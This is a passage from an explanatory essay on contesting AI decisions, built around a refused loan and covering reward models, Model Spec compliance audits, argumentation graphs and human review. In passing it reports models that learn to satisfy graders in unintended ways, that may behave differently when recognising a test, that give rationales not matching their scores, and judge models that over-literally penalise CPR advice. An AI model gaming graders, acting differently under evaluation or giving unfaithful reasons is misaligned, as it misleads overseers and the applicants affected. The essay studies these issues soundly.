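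Suppose the bank wrote a principle that its caseworker should lend responsibly and treat applicants fairly, then had a language model use it to choose between approval and refusal for several thousand old files. The woman could appeal to that principle and argue that penalising parental leave is unfair, and the bank might agree. But the score would still come from a learned reward model, so she could not inspect the calculation, and there would be no item or weight that anyone could correct.

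Developers have since moved beyond this recipe. Anthropic says it trains its Claude models on documents that fit its constitution, on example answers to difficult questions, and in a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that OpenAI had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. One purpose is to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

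Giving an AI caseworker more room for judgement can help or hurt someone contesting its decision. A caseworker with good judgement might see that parental leave doesn't suggest a borrower is unreliable, even if nobody had written an exception for it. But if it didn't see this, the woman contesting the decision would have only a broad value to cite, which is harder to use than a specific rule.

#### Judges and models

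Lawyers have long dealt with broad principles and unforeseen cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that a model is closely analogous to a judge. A judge starts from statutes, looks for patterns in earlier cases and extends them to the new one. If several readings fit, she chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy. A model likewise extends patterns in its training data, and developers try to instil principles that will guide it when the most likely answer would be bad.

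Caputo compares two alignment methods to two theories of law. Constitutional AI resembles Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles. Case-based reasoning, in which a system works from a collection of decided examples, resembles Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy.

The comparison works well for the difficulty of writing rules. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that lawmakers struggle because they don't know what facts will arise and haven't settled exactly what they want. Both problems affect the bank's third item. Whoever wrote "continuous employment" probably wasn't thinking of parental leave, and to decide whether leave counts, the bank has to work out why it cares about continuity. If it wants evidence that the applicant has a secure income, a job that her employer kept open should satisfy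 the item.

Models can also apply a rule so literally that they defeat its purpose, as some human judges do. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether answers complied with a passage in OpenAI's Model Spec about preventing imminent harm. Under that passage, the assistant should try to prevent harm, but should also give only generic advice and say that it lacks expertise. The models marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though that explanation would have prevented harm. A grader that read "continuous employment" just as literally would refuse the woman for a gap unrelated to her ability to repay.

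The comparison is much weaker when it comes to reasons. Caputo notes that judges give reasons that later judges can use. A lawyer can therefore argue that an earlier case involved different facts, and a higher court can overrule it. The bank's officers gave no reasons for their verdicts, so the woman has no earlier case that she can argue differs from hers.

A rubric with worked examples would come closer to what courts do. The bank could attach decided cases to each item, such as one where a reviewer accepted parental leave as continuous employment. The next applicant who had taken parental leave could cite that case, and the bank would have to follow it or explain why not. The bank could also store its general rules as a graph of arguments that support or attack one another.

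### Critiques written before the score

Some reward models write an assessment before they give a score. The assessment appears to give reasons, which a score alone does not, and it can make the score more accurate. In one version, the model writes its score as part of the text. In another, a second model calculates the score from the assessment.

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentRM, a model of the second kind. A language model reads the question and the candidate answers, writes its own rubric, assesses each answer against it and gives a score from 0 to 10. Another model, which starts as a copy of the first, reads the question, the answers and the whole assessment, and calculates the final score.

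Lee and colleagues train the two models together so that the final scores predict which answers people preferred. Suppose the officers preferred to refuse an applicant, and the first model writes two assessments of her file. The second model assigns refusal a probability of 0.9 given assessment A and 0.6 given assessment B. The reward for each assessment is the logarithm of that probability, which is −0.11 for A and −0.51 for B. A's reward is above their average of −0.31 and B's is below it, so training makes text like A more likely and text like B less likely.

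Lee and colleagues got good results with LatentRM. They compared it with a plain reward model and one that writes its score, all built from the same four-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each got right on RM-Bench and on PPE Correctness, a test of difficult reasoning.

| Test | Plain score | Written score | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, all | 75.7 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
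| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 61.6 | 75.9 | 81.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.8 | 64.0 | 72.1 |

The advantage is largest on the hard comparisons, where style can mislead a model. But the plain model ranked answers better on held-out safety data similar to the models' training data. Each result comes from a single training run.

This training rewards an assessment for helping the second model predict people's choices, whether or not its statements are true, so the assessment doesn't have to give the real reasons for the score. The second model also reads the original file, so the score can depend on something in the file that the assessment never mentions. If the assessment of the woman's application discussed only the size of her loan, the gap in her work record could still have lowered the final score.

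Lee and colleagues report evidence for this worry. When the written scores ranked the answers wrongly, the final scores often ranked them correctly. They count this as a strength, because the second model uses the assessment as evidence without simply copying its verdict, and this does improve accuracy. But a bank using such a system might have to send the woman a refusal along with an assessment that rated approval higher. She could fairly ask what had outweighed the assessment, and the bank could show her only another learned score.

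LatentRM has to write its assessment without knowing which answer people preferred, which removes one source of false reasons. Lee and colleagues decided against training a writer that already knew the preferred answer, partly because it might invent a justification to match. Their experiments measure accuracy and the quality of the models that LatentRM trains, but not faithfulness. A bank could test faithfulness by changing statements in the assessment and checking whether the score changes, much as researchers test other written rationales.

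A model that writes its own score avoids the mismatch between text and result, because the written score is the result. The reasons it writes before the score may still not reflect how it reached that score, but an applicant who refuted them could ask the bank to run the assessment again without the mistake.

### Whether the written rule decided the case

A rubric that scores applications directly determines the decision, apart from any errors by the grader. Most of the research described here instead uses the rubric to train a model. Suppose the bank had used its three items to train the caseworker. The caseworker would not use the rubric when it later decided an application, just as it would not use a reward model. It may have learned the rubric imperfectly, or learned to satisfy the grader in ways the bank never intended. The bank could then show the woman a clear and reasonable rubric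 that had little to do with her refusal.

How serious this is depends partly on how closely models follow the documents they are trained on. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested chatbots against their own developers' published rules, using models from the same developer as judges. Anthropic's models complied in about 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent. Some of the recorded failures, including the one over CPR, were the judges' mistakes.

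Later models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec more often than GPT-4o did. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests on 596 everyday prompts, in which compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. An automated grader rated each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a tougher audit, which split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable requirements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then tried to make models violate them in long conversations. The violation rate for Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent with Sonnet 4.6, and the rate for the Model Spec fell from 11.7 percent with GPT-4o to 3.6 percent with GPT-5.2. These rates are lower than OpenAI's own non-compliance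 rates partly because the audit counted only violations that a further check confirmed, whereas OpenAI counted any answer that scored below 6.

All these models have successors, which may follow their documents more closely, but the documents also change. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October update to its Model Spec.

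The improvement supports the use of written standards, because it suggests that developers can get a model to behave largely as a long document requires. But it doesn't settle an individual appeal. A caseworker that complied with the bank's rubric in 98 percent of cases would still break it in 200 of every 10,000 applications, and the woman's might be one of them. A model can also do what a rule requires for some reason other than the rule. The audit could not establish whether the gains came from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested.

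GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about how a model behaves from evidence about how its developer built it, and finds significant gaps in both. Both kinds concern chatbots from large developers. Neither kind of evidence would exist for the bank's caseworker unless the bank tested it on loan files and kept records of its training.

The bank can narrow the gap by running the rubric on any refusal that someone contests. Suppose a reviewer accepts that the woman was employed throughout her leave, and her application scores 1.00 on the rubric. The caseworker then didn't follow the bank's own standard, and the woman should get the loan whatever caused the refusal.

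The reverse case is harder. Another parent might score 0.60 because her repayments would take too much of her income. The rubric would justify refusing her, but it would not show whether the caseworker had actually refused her because of her parental leave. The bank could avoid this problem by basing the decision on the rubric alone, but it would then lose anything the caseworker could notice that the rubric's three items don't cover.

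## Decisions built from arguments for and against

A rubric covers only the items its writers thought of. The bank could instead have software list the arguments for and against each loan, work out how they affect one another, and let the applicant add her own. Leofante and colleagues recommend this approach, called computational argumentation, for contestable systems. It represents information as arguments that attack or support each other, and uses fixed rules to calculate which conclusion prevails. They favour it because the same graph of arguments can explain a decision, include the challenger's grounds as new arguments, and be edited by the organisation when a challenge succeeds.

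### The refused loan as a graph

The usual structure is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). It consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, a list of which support which, and a starting score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The starting score represents an argument's strength before anyone considers the others. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength, also between 0 and 1.

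Suppose the bank uses a QBAF instead of its caseworker to decide the woman's application. The top argument is "approve the loan", which starts with a neutral score of 0.5. "Her income is steady" supports it with a score of 0.6, and "her work record has an eleven-month gap" attacks it with a score of 0.8. The bank lends if the final score of "approve the loan" is above 0.5.

One common formula is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all its supporters into another. For strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is

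F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. Let v₀ be the argument's starting score, a the combined strength of its attackers and s the combined strength of its supporters. Its final strength is

- v₀ − v₀(a − s) if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters;
- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if the supporters are stronger.

An argument therefore loses a share of its starting score when the attack on it is stronger than its support, and moves a share of the distance to 1 when the support is stronger. The calculation begins with arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their starting scores, and then moves to the arguments they attack or support. For the woman, "approve" ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.40, so the bank refuses her.

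She then sends a letter from her employer showing that she was on parental leave for all eleven months. The letter has a score of 0.7 and attacks the argument about the gap, whose score falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24. The score for "approve" rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.24) = 0.68.

| Argument | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Her income is steady | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Her work record has a gap | 0.80 | 0.24 |
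| Approve the loan | 0.40 | 0.68 |

She could also have worked out in advance how strong a reply she needed. Any reply stronger than 0.25 would bring the gap argument below 0.6, the point at which "Approve" passes 0.5. The two scores from the bank's reward model gave her no comparable target.

She gains this only if the graph makes the decision. If the bank kept its caseworker and drew up a graph afterwards, the graph would be another post-hoc explanation. Converting the reward model itself into a graph wouldn't help much either. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) points out that some neural networks can be read as argument graphs, with neurons as arguments and connections as attacks and supports. But an applicant can't dispute an argument that consists of one neuron among thousands.

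### Language models that argue both sides

Loan officers would save no time if they had to write the arguments for every application by hand. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use a language model to write them. They prompt it for one short argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, and allow it to reply that it has no valid argument. In a deeper version, the model also generates an argument for and against each of those two arguments, which makes seven in all, counting the claim. The model then estimates how likely each argument is to be valid, and these estimates become the starting scores. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final score, and the claim counts as true if that score is above 0.5.

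Mixtral, an open model, labeled the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain as false, both when asked directly and when reasoning step by step. When it had to produce arguments for and against the claim, it gave a score of 0.85 to an argument that the works had been controversial and 0.70 to one about the lack of precise historical records. The claim's final score was 0.75, which changed the verdict to true.

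Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set concerned common misconceptions, another required several steps of reasoning, and the third came from medical exams. Each claim's starting score was either 0.5 or the model's own estimate of how likely the claim was to be true. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in some of the tests for the version with one argument on each side.

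| Model and claims | Chain of thought | Arguments, claim starts at model's estimate | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 76 | 81 | 72 |
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 79 | 81 | 74 |
| Mistral, several steps | 68 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, medical | 67 | 57 | 56 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85 | 83 | 74 |

Freedman and colleagues describe their method's accuracy as comparable with that of chain of thought. That is fair on the whole, although chain of thought was usually a little better. Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, the best version of their method beat chain of thought six times, tied once and did worse 15 times, usually by five points or less. All the models are now old, and newer ones may write better arguments.

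The last column is more of a problem for appeals. When the claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments could decide the verdict, GPT-4o got 74 percent of the medical claims right. When the claim started at GPT-4o's own estimate, it got 83 percent right, but the estimate alone got 82 percent. The other models show a similar pattern. Much of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from an estimate that the model gives no argument for.

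Suppose the bank's model had started "approve" at 0.2 because of such an opinion. The woman's letter would still cut the gap argument to 0.24, but "approve" would reach only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.49. She would still be refused, even though she had answered the only argument against her.

### What the two guarantees cover

Someone who tells a chatbot about her parental leave can't be sure that it will become more favourable to her. Freedman and colleagues prove that an argument graph responds more dependably. Their proof counts the attacks on the path from an argument to the top of the graph. The argument is pro if the number is even and con if it is odd. The employer's letter attacks an argument that itself attacks approving the loan, which makes two attacks, so the letter is a pro argument.

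A formula has *base score contestability* if raising the starting score of a pro argument never lowers the final strength of the top argument, and raising the starting score of a con argument never increases that strength. It has *argument relation contestability* if the same holds for adding a new pro or con argument. DF-QuAD has both properties. The proof traces a change up through the graph. Each attack along the way reverses the direction of the change, and each support preserves it. The proof requires every argument to have exactly one path to the top.

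The two properties guarantee that a successful challenge won't move the DF-QuAD result the wrong way, but not that the result will move at all. Freedman and colleagues claim more in their introduction, where they write that changing the graph will have a "measurable effect" on the output. Suppose the bank's graph also contains the argument "this loan exceeds the legal limit", with a strength of 1. The combined attack on "approve" is then 1 whatever happens to the gap argument, so "approve" is still at 0.30 after the letter.

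An alternative formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies stricter versions of both properties, which require the result to change except in extreme cases. With that formula, the letter would raise "approve" from 0.20 to 0.27, and the bank would still refuse the loan. If the loan exceeded the limit, refusal would be correct. But an applicant told that her evidence was certain to count might reasonably have expected it to have a larger effect.

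Neither property determines who may change the graph. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a user spots a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects a wrong verdict. A bank would be unlikely to let applicants edit its scores, so the woman would need a reviewer to accept her letter and decide how much it should count.

### One graph for many applicants

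Correcting the woman's graph would not help the next parent, because the language model would write new arguments for that parent's application. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with a system called ArgEval, which builds general graphs from an organisation's policy documents before it considers any individual, then reuses them.

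They tried it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read four clinical guidelines and listed the treatments they mentioned, and the researchers kept nine. For each treatment, the model wrote a graph of arguments for and against it and specified when each argument applies. For example, an argument against surgery might apply only to patients below a certain level of general fitness. When a new patient arrives, the language model only has to extract the relevant facts from the case description. Software then removes the arguments that don't apply, and DF-QuAD scores the treatment.

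The test used 360 invented patients, who covered every combination of four ages, five fitness levels, three tumour locations, three results for a tumour marker, and two sexes. With nine treatments per patient, this made 3,240 labels, each marking a treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The labels came from rules that a clinical oncologist informed and reviewed. The scoring was lenient because any value from 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe recommended", a range that overlaps with those for the other two labels.

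The best variant of ArgEval matched 88.2 percent of the labels, and the worst matched 44.3 percent. Language models that scored each treatment directly from the same guideline passages matched 86.3 and 87.8 percent. Small design choices had large and inconsistent effects on ArgEval. For example, adding a template of questions to guide the model's arguments raised one variant from 69 to 80 percent but lowered a deeper variant from 85 to 70 percent. Much of this spread is probably because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient.

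ArgEval also did worse when the language model estimated the starting score of the treatment itself, although a similar estimate had helped with the true-or-false claims. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high general score may still be wrong for a particular patient. This would give a bank a practical reason to start every application at 0.5, which is also fairer to an applicant who wants to win by argument.

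#### Two corrections for one patient

Dejl and colleagues then contested the results for one patient, using a variant with a middling match rate of 80.1 percent. It had correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked a longer course and surgery above a suitable drug. The graph for the longer course correctly included the argument that older patients usually do better with the short one, but arguments about the patient's fitness outweighed it. The researchers raised the scores of arguments against the longer course and lowered those of arguments for it until its overall score fell just below 0.5. The graph for surgery contained the right objections, but the language model had not recognised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts it had to extract.

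These corrections raised the match rate for all 360 patients to 87.8 percent, slightly above every other method tested with the same language model. The result is good evidence that a correction in one case can improve others without anyone retraining a model. It is weaker evidence about how much a real appeal would achieve, because the researchers chose the case and made the corrections themselves. The patients were also unusually alike. A third had tumours in the thalamus, so the correction about surgery was bound to affect many of them.

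A bank could build a general graph from its lending guide. If the woman's appeal succeeded, the bank could add a condition so that the argument about gaps no longer applied to parental leave, and the next parent would not have to appeal. A mistaken correction would also apply to later applicants. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, address a similar risk in a system for labelling data about heating and cooling equipment. They propose that a decision should become a precedent for later cases only after someone has verified it, and that reviewers should be able to withdraw it.

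### Adjusting the graph to reach a wanted answer

The researchers worked backwards from the answer they wanted when they changed scores until the longer course of radiotherapy fell below 0.5. Yin and colleagues turn this into a general method. In their graphs, each attack or support also has a weight between 0 and 1, which represents how relevant one argument is to another and multiplies the strength of the attacking or supporting argument. A person sets the final strength they want the top argument to have, and an algorithm looks for weights that produce it.

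The algorithm increases each weight by a tiny amount and records how much the result changes. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that brings the result closer to the target, and repeats this until the result is close enough. It reached the target in every test, but the tests used only randomly generated graphs and targets that had been proved reachable.

One of their examples is a film recommender that rates a film at 0.83 for a user who thinks it deserves 0.3. Changing the weights makes sense there, because the recommendation is supposed to reflect the user's taste. But a loan applicant's wish to be approved isn't evidence that the bank should approve her.

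The fact that some set of weights supports a decision isn't enough to justify it, because the bank could reach the opposite decision from the same evidence by changing the weights. In the woman's graph before she sent the letter, "approve" ends at 0.40 with both weights at 1. If the bank halves the weight of the gap argument, "approve" ends at 0.60 and she gets the loan. Yin and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of weights can produce any value between the lowest and highest possible results, which here are 0.10 and 0.80. After she sent the letter, the bank could cut the letter's weight to 0.3, which would lower "approve" from 0.68 to 0.48 and restore the refusal.

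The method is more useful for finding out what a decision depends on. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes to the starting scores, preferably the smallest, that would reorder the options, such as ranking acceptance of a credit application above rejection. Sometimes no such changes exist, for instance when the only scores open to change have no connection to either option. Whoever decides which scores are open to change can therefore rule out a successful appeal in advance.

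For the woman, the relevant change is lowering the gap argument's score from 0.8 to below 0.6. To justify this, she would need a reason that doesn't depend on the result she wants, such as repayment records in which gaps don't predict default.

### Where the arguments and scores come from

Freedman and colleagues call their graphs faithful explanations, and this is correct for the step from the graph to the verdict, where anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. But the graph doesn't explain why the language model gave the gap argument 0.8. The woman might now face three unexplained numbers from a language model instead of one from a reward model.

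The starting scores can also be unreliable. Akhtar and Freeman warn that the scores in their demonstration system come from the model, are uncalibrated, and can vary between runs. If the bank's model gave the gap a score of 0.8 on one run and 0.55 on another, the woman's result would depend on which run the bank used.

A prejudice could also enter the graph without appearing as an argument. Suppose the model would normally rate her steady income at 0.8, but rates it at 0.6 because of the gap. Even if she completely refuted the argument about the gap, the gap would still lower her score through the argument about income. The bank would have to rerun her file without the gap to detect this.

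Learned preferences could return through the scores given to arguments. Earlier researchers asked people to choose between pairs of arguments, then trained models on those choices to judge argument quality. Developers train reward models the same way. Because such data is expensive to collect, Freedman and colleagues used a general-purpose language model instead. If a bank trained its argument scorer on its officers' choices, every number in the graph would come from a small reward model.

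#### Replies from supporters

Supporters can fairly answer that several small judgements are easier to dispute than one large one. "An eleven-month gap counts 0.8 against this loan" is a specific claim that an applicant can deny, and a reviewer can ask whether 0.8 is reasonable. Requiring a source for each argument also helps. In an invented example from Akhtar and Freeman, an argument that an air handler has a faulty sensor is based on a service bulletin and scores 0.80. A reviewer sees that the bulletin covers serial numbers 1000 to 1999, but this unit's number is 2407, so she removes the argument. She also adds an argument based on a technician's note that a new sensor had not fixed the fault, and the system changes its diagnosis.

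The model that wrote the arguments doesn't have to supply the scores. Akhtar and Freeman suggest a written rubric for first checking whether a source applies to the case and then rating how direct and specific the evidence is, with a record of who did the rating. They also suggest using a separate model as the assessor. With a rubric, the woman could dispute the 0.8 in the same ways one can dispute an item in a lending rubric.

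Freedman and colleagues doubt that human ratings are the right standard for the scores, because people would probably disagree widely about how strong an argument is. They prefer to judge the scores by whether the final verdicts are correct. That is reasonable for claims that are true or false, but it doesn't work for decisions without a right answer, such as whom to interview.

### Winning with weak arguments

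Adding a pro argument can never lower the DF-QuAD result, so a challenger has an incentive to add as many as she can. Suppose that instead of sending the letter about her leave, the woman adds four minor points in her favour, such as having lived at the same address for years, each scoring 0.2. Together with her steady income, they have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.8⁴ = 0.84. This is more than the gap's 0.80, so "approve" ends at 0.52 and she gets the loan without having answered the objection. Even if each point scored only 0.05, fourteen would be enough, and a chatbot could write them in seconds.

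She could also repeat herself by submitting her payslips and her tax return as separate arguments for a steady income. If each is worth 0.6, their combined strength is again 0.84. DF-QuAD combines strengths using the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events will happen. This is reasonable for independent arguments, but the payslips and tax return are not independent because they report the same salary. Akhtar and Freeman notice a similar flaw in their own example, where two arguments for the faulty sensor come from a single warranty claim.

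Changing the formula may not help. The quadratic energy model adds strengths directly, so two points worth 0.2 would be enough for the woman. The formula in Akhtar and Freeman's system gives an isolated argument a strength of at least 0.50 even when its starting score is 0, so an argument's presence can matter more than its quality.

The bank's software can also inflate the bank's side by counting the same fact twice. If the language model lists "an eleven-month gap" and "no payslips for eleven months" as separate attacks of 0.8 each, "approve" starts out at 0.32. The employer's letter answers the first attack, but this raises the result only to 0.38. Each argument can have only one path to "approve", so the applicant would have to enter the letter again, against the argument about payslips, to reach 0.59 and win, but she might well assume that entering it once was enough.

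A reviewer could prevent much of this by merging arguments that rest on the same fact and rejecting irrelevant ones. This would slow appeals and give the reviewer considerable power, since whether two arguments count as one can decide the case. The reviewer should at least have to record each merger and the reason for it, so that the applicant can object.

### Whether applicants could use such a system

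The experiments on claims and on tumour treatments measured accuracy, not whether people could contest a result. Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate their method with people, while Dejl and colleagues and Yin and colleagues left user studies to future work. Akhtar and Freeman designed their system for expert reviewers but have not measured its effect on the reviewers' workload or the quality of their decisions. Leofante and colleagues cite user studies in which the chance to contest a decision affected how fair people thought an AI system was, but an applicant could feel fairly treated by a system she had no real chance of persuading.

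A graph with three arguments is easy to read, and Dejl and colleagues limited their graphs to two layers of argument partly to avoid overburdening users. The numbers may cause more trouble than the words. In Akhtar and Freeman's demonstration, two labels for a temperature sensor had almost equal margins of 0.045 and 0.044. The display rescaled these to 1.00 and 0.99, which a reviewer could easily mistake for near certainty about both.

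An applicant's evidence also has to go in the right place in the graph. The woman could write "I was on parental leave" and let a language model add it. Suppose the bank gives her letter a score of only 0.4. If the language model enters it as an attack on the gap argument, "approve" rises to 0.56 and she gets the loan. If the model enters it as a direct argument for approval instead, "approve" reaches only 0.48 and the refusal stands. Few applicants would notice the difference without help.

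## Human review and the record of real appeals

An applicant who can't follow a graph of arguments could ask for a simpler process, a de novo review by a competent person who would write their own reasons for approving or refusing the loan. If the reviewer wrote that her income was too low, she could reply with payslips, whereas a score gives her nothing specific to dispute.

The case for this kind of review is that the standard for a right decision usually exists before anyone builds the software. Landau and colleagues give the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". They argue that a claimant must be free to show the reviewer factors that the software did not consider but that are relevant to the legal standard. A reviewer who starts from an explanation of the software's output might never look beyond the factors it used. On this view, a learned reward is no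 worse than any other opaque system, because the reviewer sets it aside.

Some reviewers already decide appeals without needing an account of how the original decision was reached. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between social media users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, describes one such case in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The reviewers saw that both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require, and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

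A fresh decision can still fail the applicant. She has to guess what evidence to send, and the officer may see the caseworker's answer and defer to it instead of deciding afresh. Even if he approves her loan, the caseworker does not change. Landau and colleagues point out that individual challenges can uncover errors that affect many people, but an officer who never asks why the caseworker refused her is unlikely to uncover one.

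### Whether reviewers correct software or follow it

In experiments on deference, researchers give people cases with advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often people follow it. One of the clearest results comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

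The participants were trained and had the scan in front of them, so they had what they needed to disagree. A loan officer who reads a file with "refuse" at the top is in much the same position. The experiment also suggests that expertise helps but isn't enough, which is a problem for laws that rely on the reviewer's competence.

Hiring decisions show a similar effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. Some of these people saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured candidates of a particular race. Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them up to about 90 percent of the time. The jobs weren't real, and a professional recruiter might have taken more care.

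Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report more encouraging results in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but people may still defer to both.

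The best evidence from real work comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software show staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The scores that admissions officers saw at the selective American university discussed earlier also had little influence on them.

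One plausible explanation for the difference is that some reviewers had information beyond what the system used. Hotline staff had information from the call that the score did not reflect, and the admissions officers had essays and references. The radiologists had only the same image that the AI system had supposedly analyzed. If this is right, the letter from the woman's employer would help her both by proving her leave and by giving the officer information the caseworker didn't have. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none of them gave reviewers the output of a reward model.

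The bank can easily reduce the officer's deference by hiding the caseworker's answer until he has written his decision. He would still know that the caseworker had refused her, since people rarely appeal approvals. Mixing some approved applications into his pile would prevent him from inferring this, though he would have more to read.

### What people want from an appeal

Even an independent reviewer can leave the applicant guessing what to send. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each read a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of an illegal holiday rental and warned of a fine of up to 21,750 euros. The letter mentioned an AI system, which the researchers modelled on one that Amsterdam had designed but had not deployed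 by January 2024.

All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, because their response depended on the reason. Someone who had broken the rules would accept the warning, and someone with a licence would send in the licence. Someone who had never rented out the property would have the hardest task, since it is difficult to prove that nothing happened. Some participants wanted to question the system itself, but only in that last situation.

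The researchers then showed participants an explanation in the style of Shapley values, which listed "street code" at +3.87 and "anonymous reporter" at +2.5, among other features. Participants found it useless for this purpose. "There has to be a concrete reasoning behind it," one of them said. They wanted evidence of a violation and the rule it broke. A human investigator could supply both without examining how the model works, which supports the case for fresh review. But participants wanted this information before they appealed, so the city would have to investigate before writing the letter. One participant suggested that employees contest the AI system's findings before sending anything out.

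Participants generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought software would be unable to change the result, and a person could handle unclear situations. Many also wanted the reviewer to understand AI, and many wanted an independent third party to ask questions on their behalf. They thought it was unfair for an innocent person to have to correct the system's mistake, and a few wanted compensation for their time. They thought they could challenge the system as a whole only as a group, because several people with similar letters could spot a pattern that one person couldn't.

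Yurrita and colleagues studied a small sample of 21 people, nine of whom had a background in computer science or engineering. They found that participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information. A broader sample would probably contain more people like them.

*What's the Appeal?* (2022), a larger study of preferences by Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who conducted the review, how they conducted it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also thought the fairest process was the one most likely to produce a favourable outcome, so their preference for human reviewers is poor evidence that humans review more accurately.

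In an online experiment reported in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), explanations and appeal mechanisms both made people rate the decision procedure as fairer. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight did the same, though a later study in the same thesis found a positive effect of human intervention.

For people with few resources, none of this may be enough. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of people applying for public services in the United States and India, found that applicants needed an explanation of a refusal but often couldn't act on it. Some were afraid to contest the decision, and others had no access to legal knowledge. The study also questions whether human review is enough to make an automated process accountable.

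### Appeals against online platforms

Online platforms have the largest published record of appeals. They moderate content with both software and human moderators, and nobody has shown that their decisions rest on reward models. Their reviewers can also compare a post with a written rule, while the bank's caseworker has no such rule. The record is therefore evidence of how appeals work when there is a standard, and an appeal against a learned preference could probably achieve less.

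Platforms handle most appeals internally. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. That rate covers only decisions that users appealed, so it doesn't show how many of all moderation decisions are wrong.

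A user who loses can go to an outside body. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain that there were eleven such bodies by September 2026, all free to users, and that the platform pays whether or not it wins. They argue that the fee structure has come to reward the number of cases a body handles rather than the quality of its decisions.

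Appeals Centre Europe has published detailed figures for the year to March 2026. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports newer figures, for a period that overlaps with that year by six months.

| Stage | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Eligible disputes | 12,400 | More than 19,600, on first assessment |
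| Decisions after reviewing the content | 2,907 | Nearly 5,000 |
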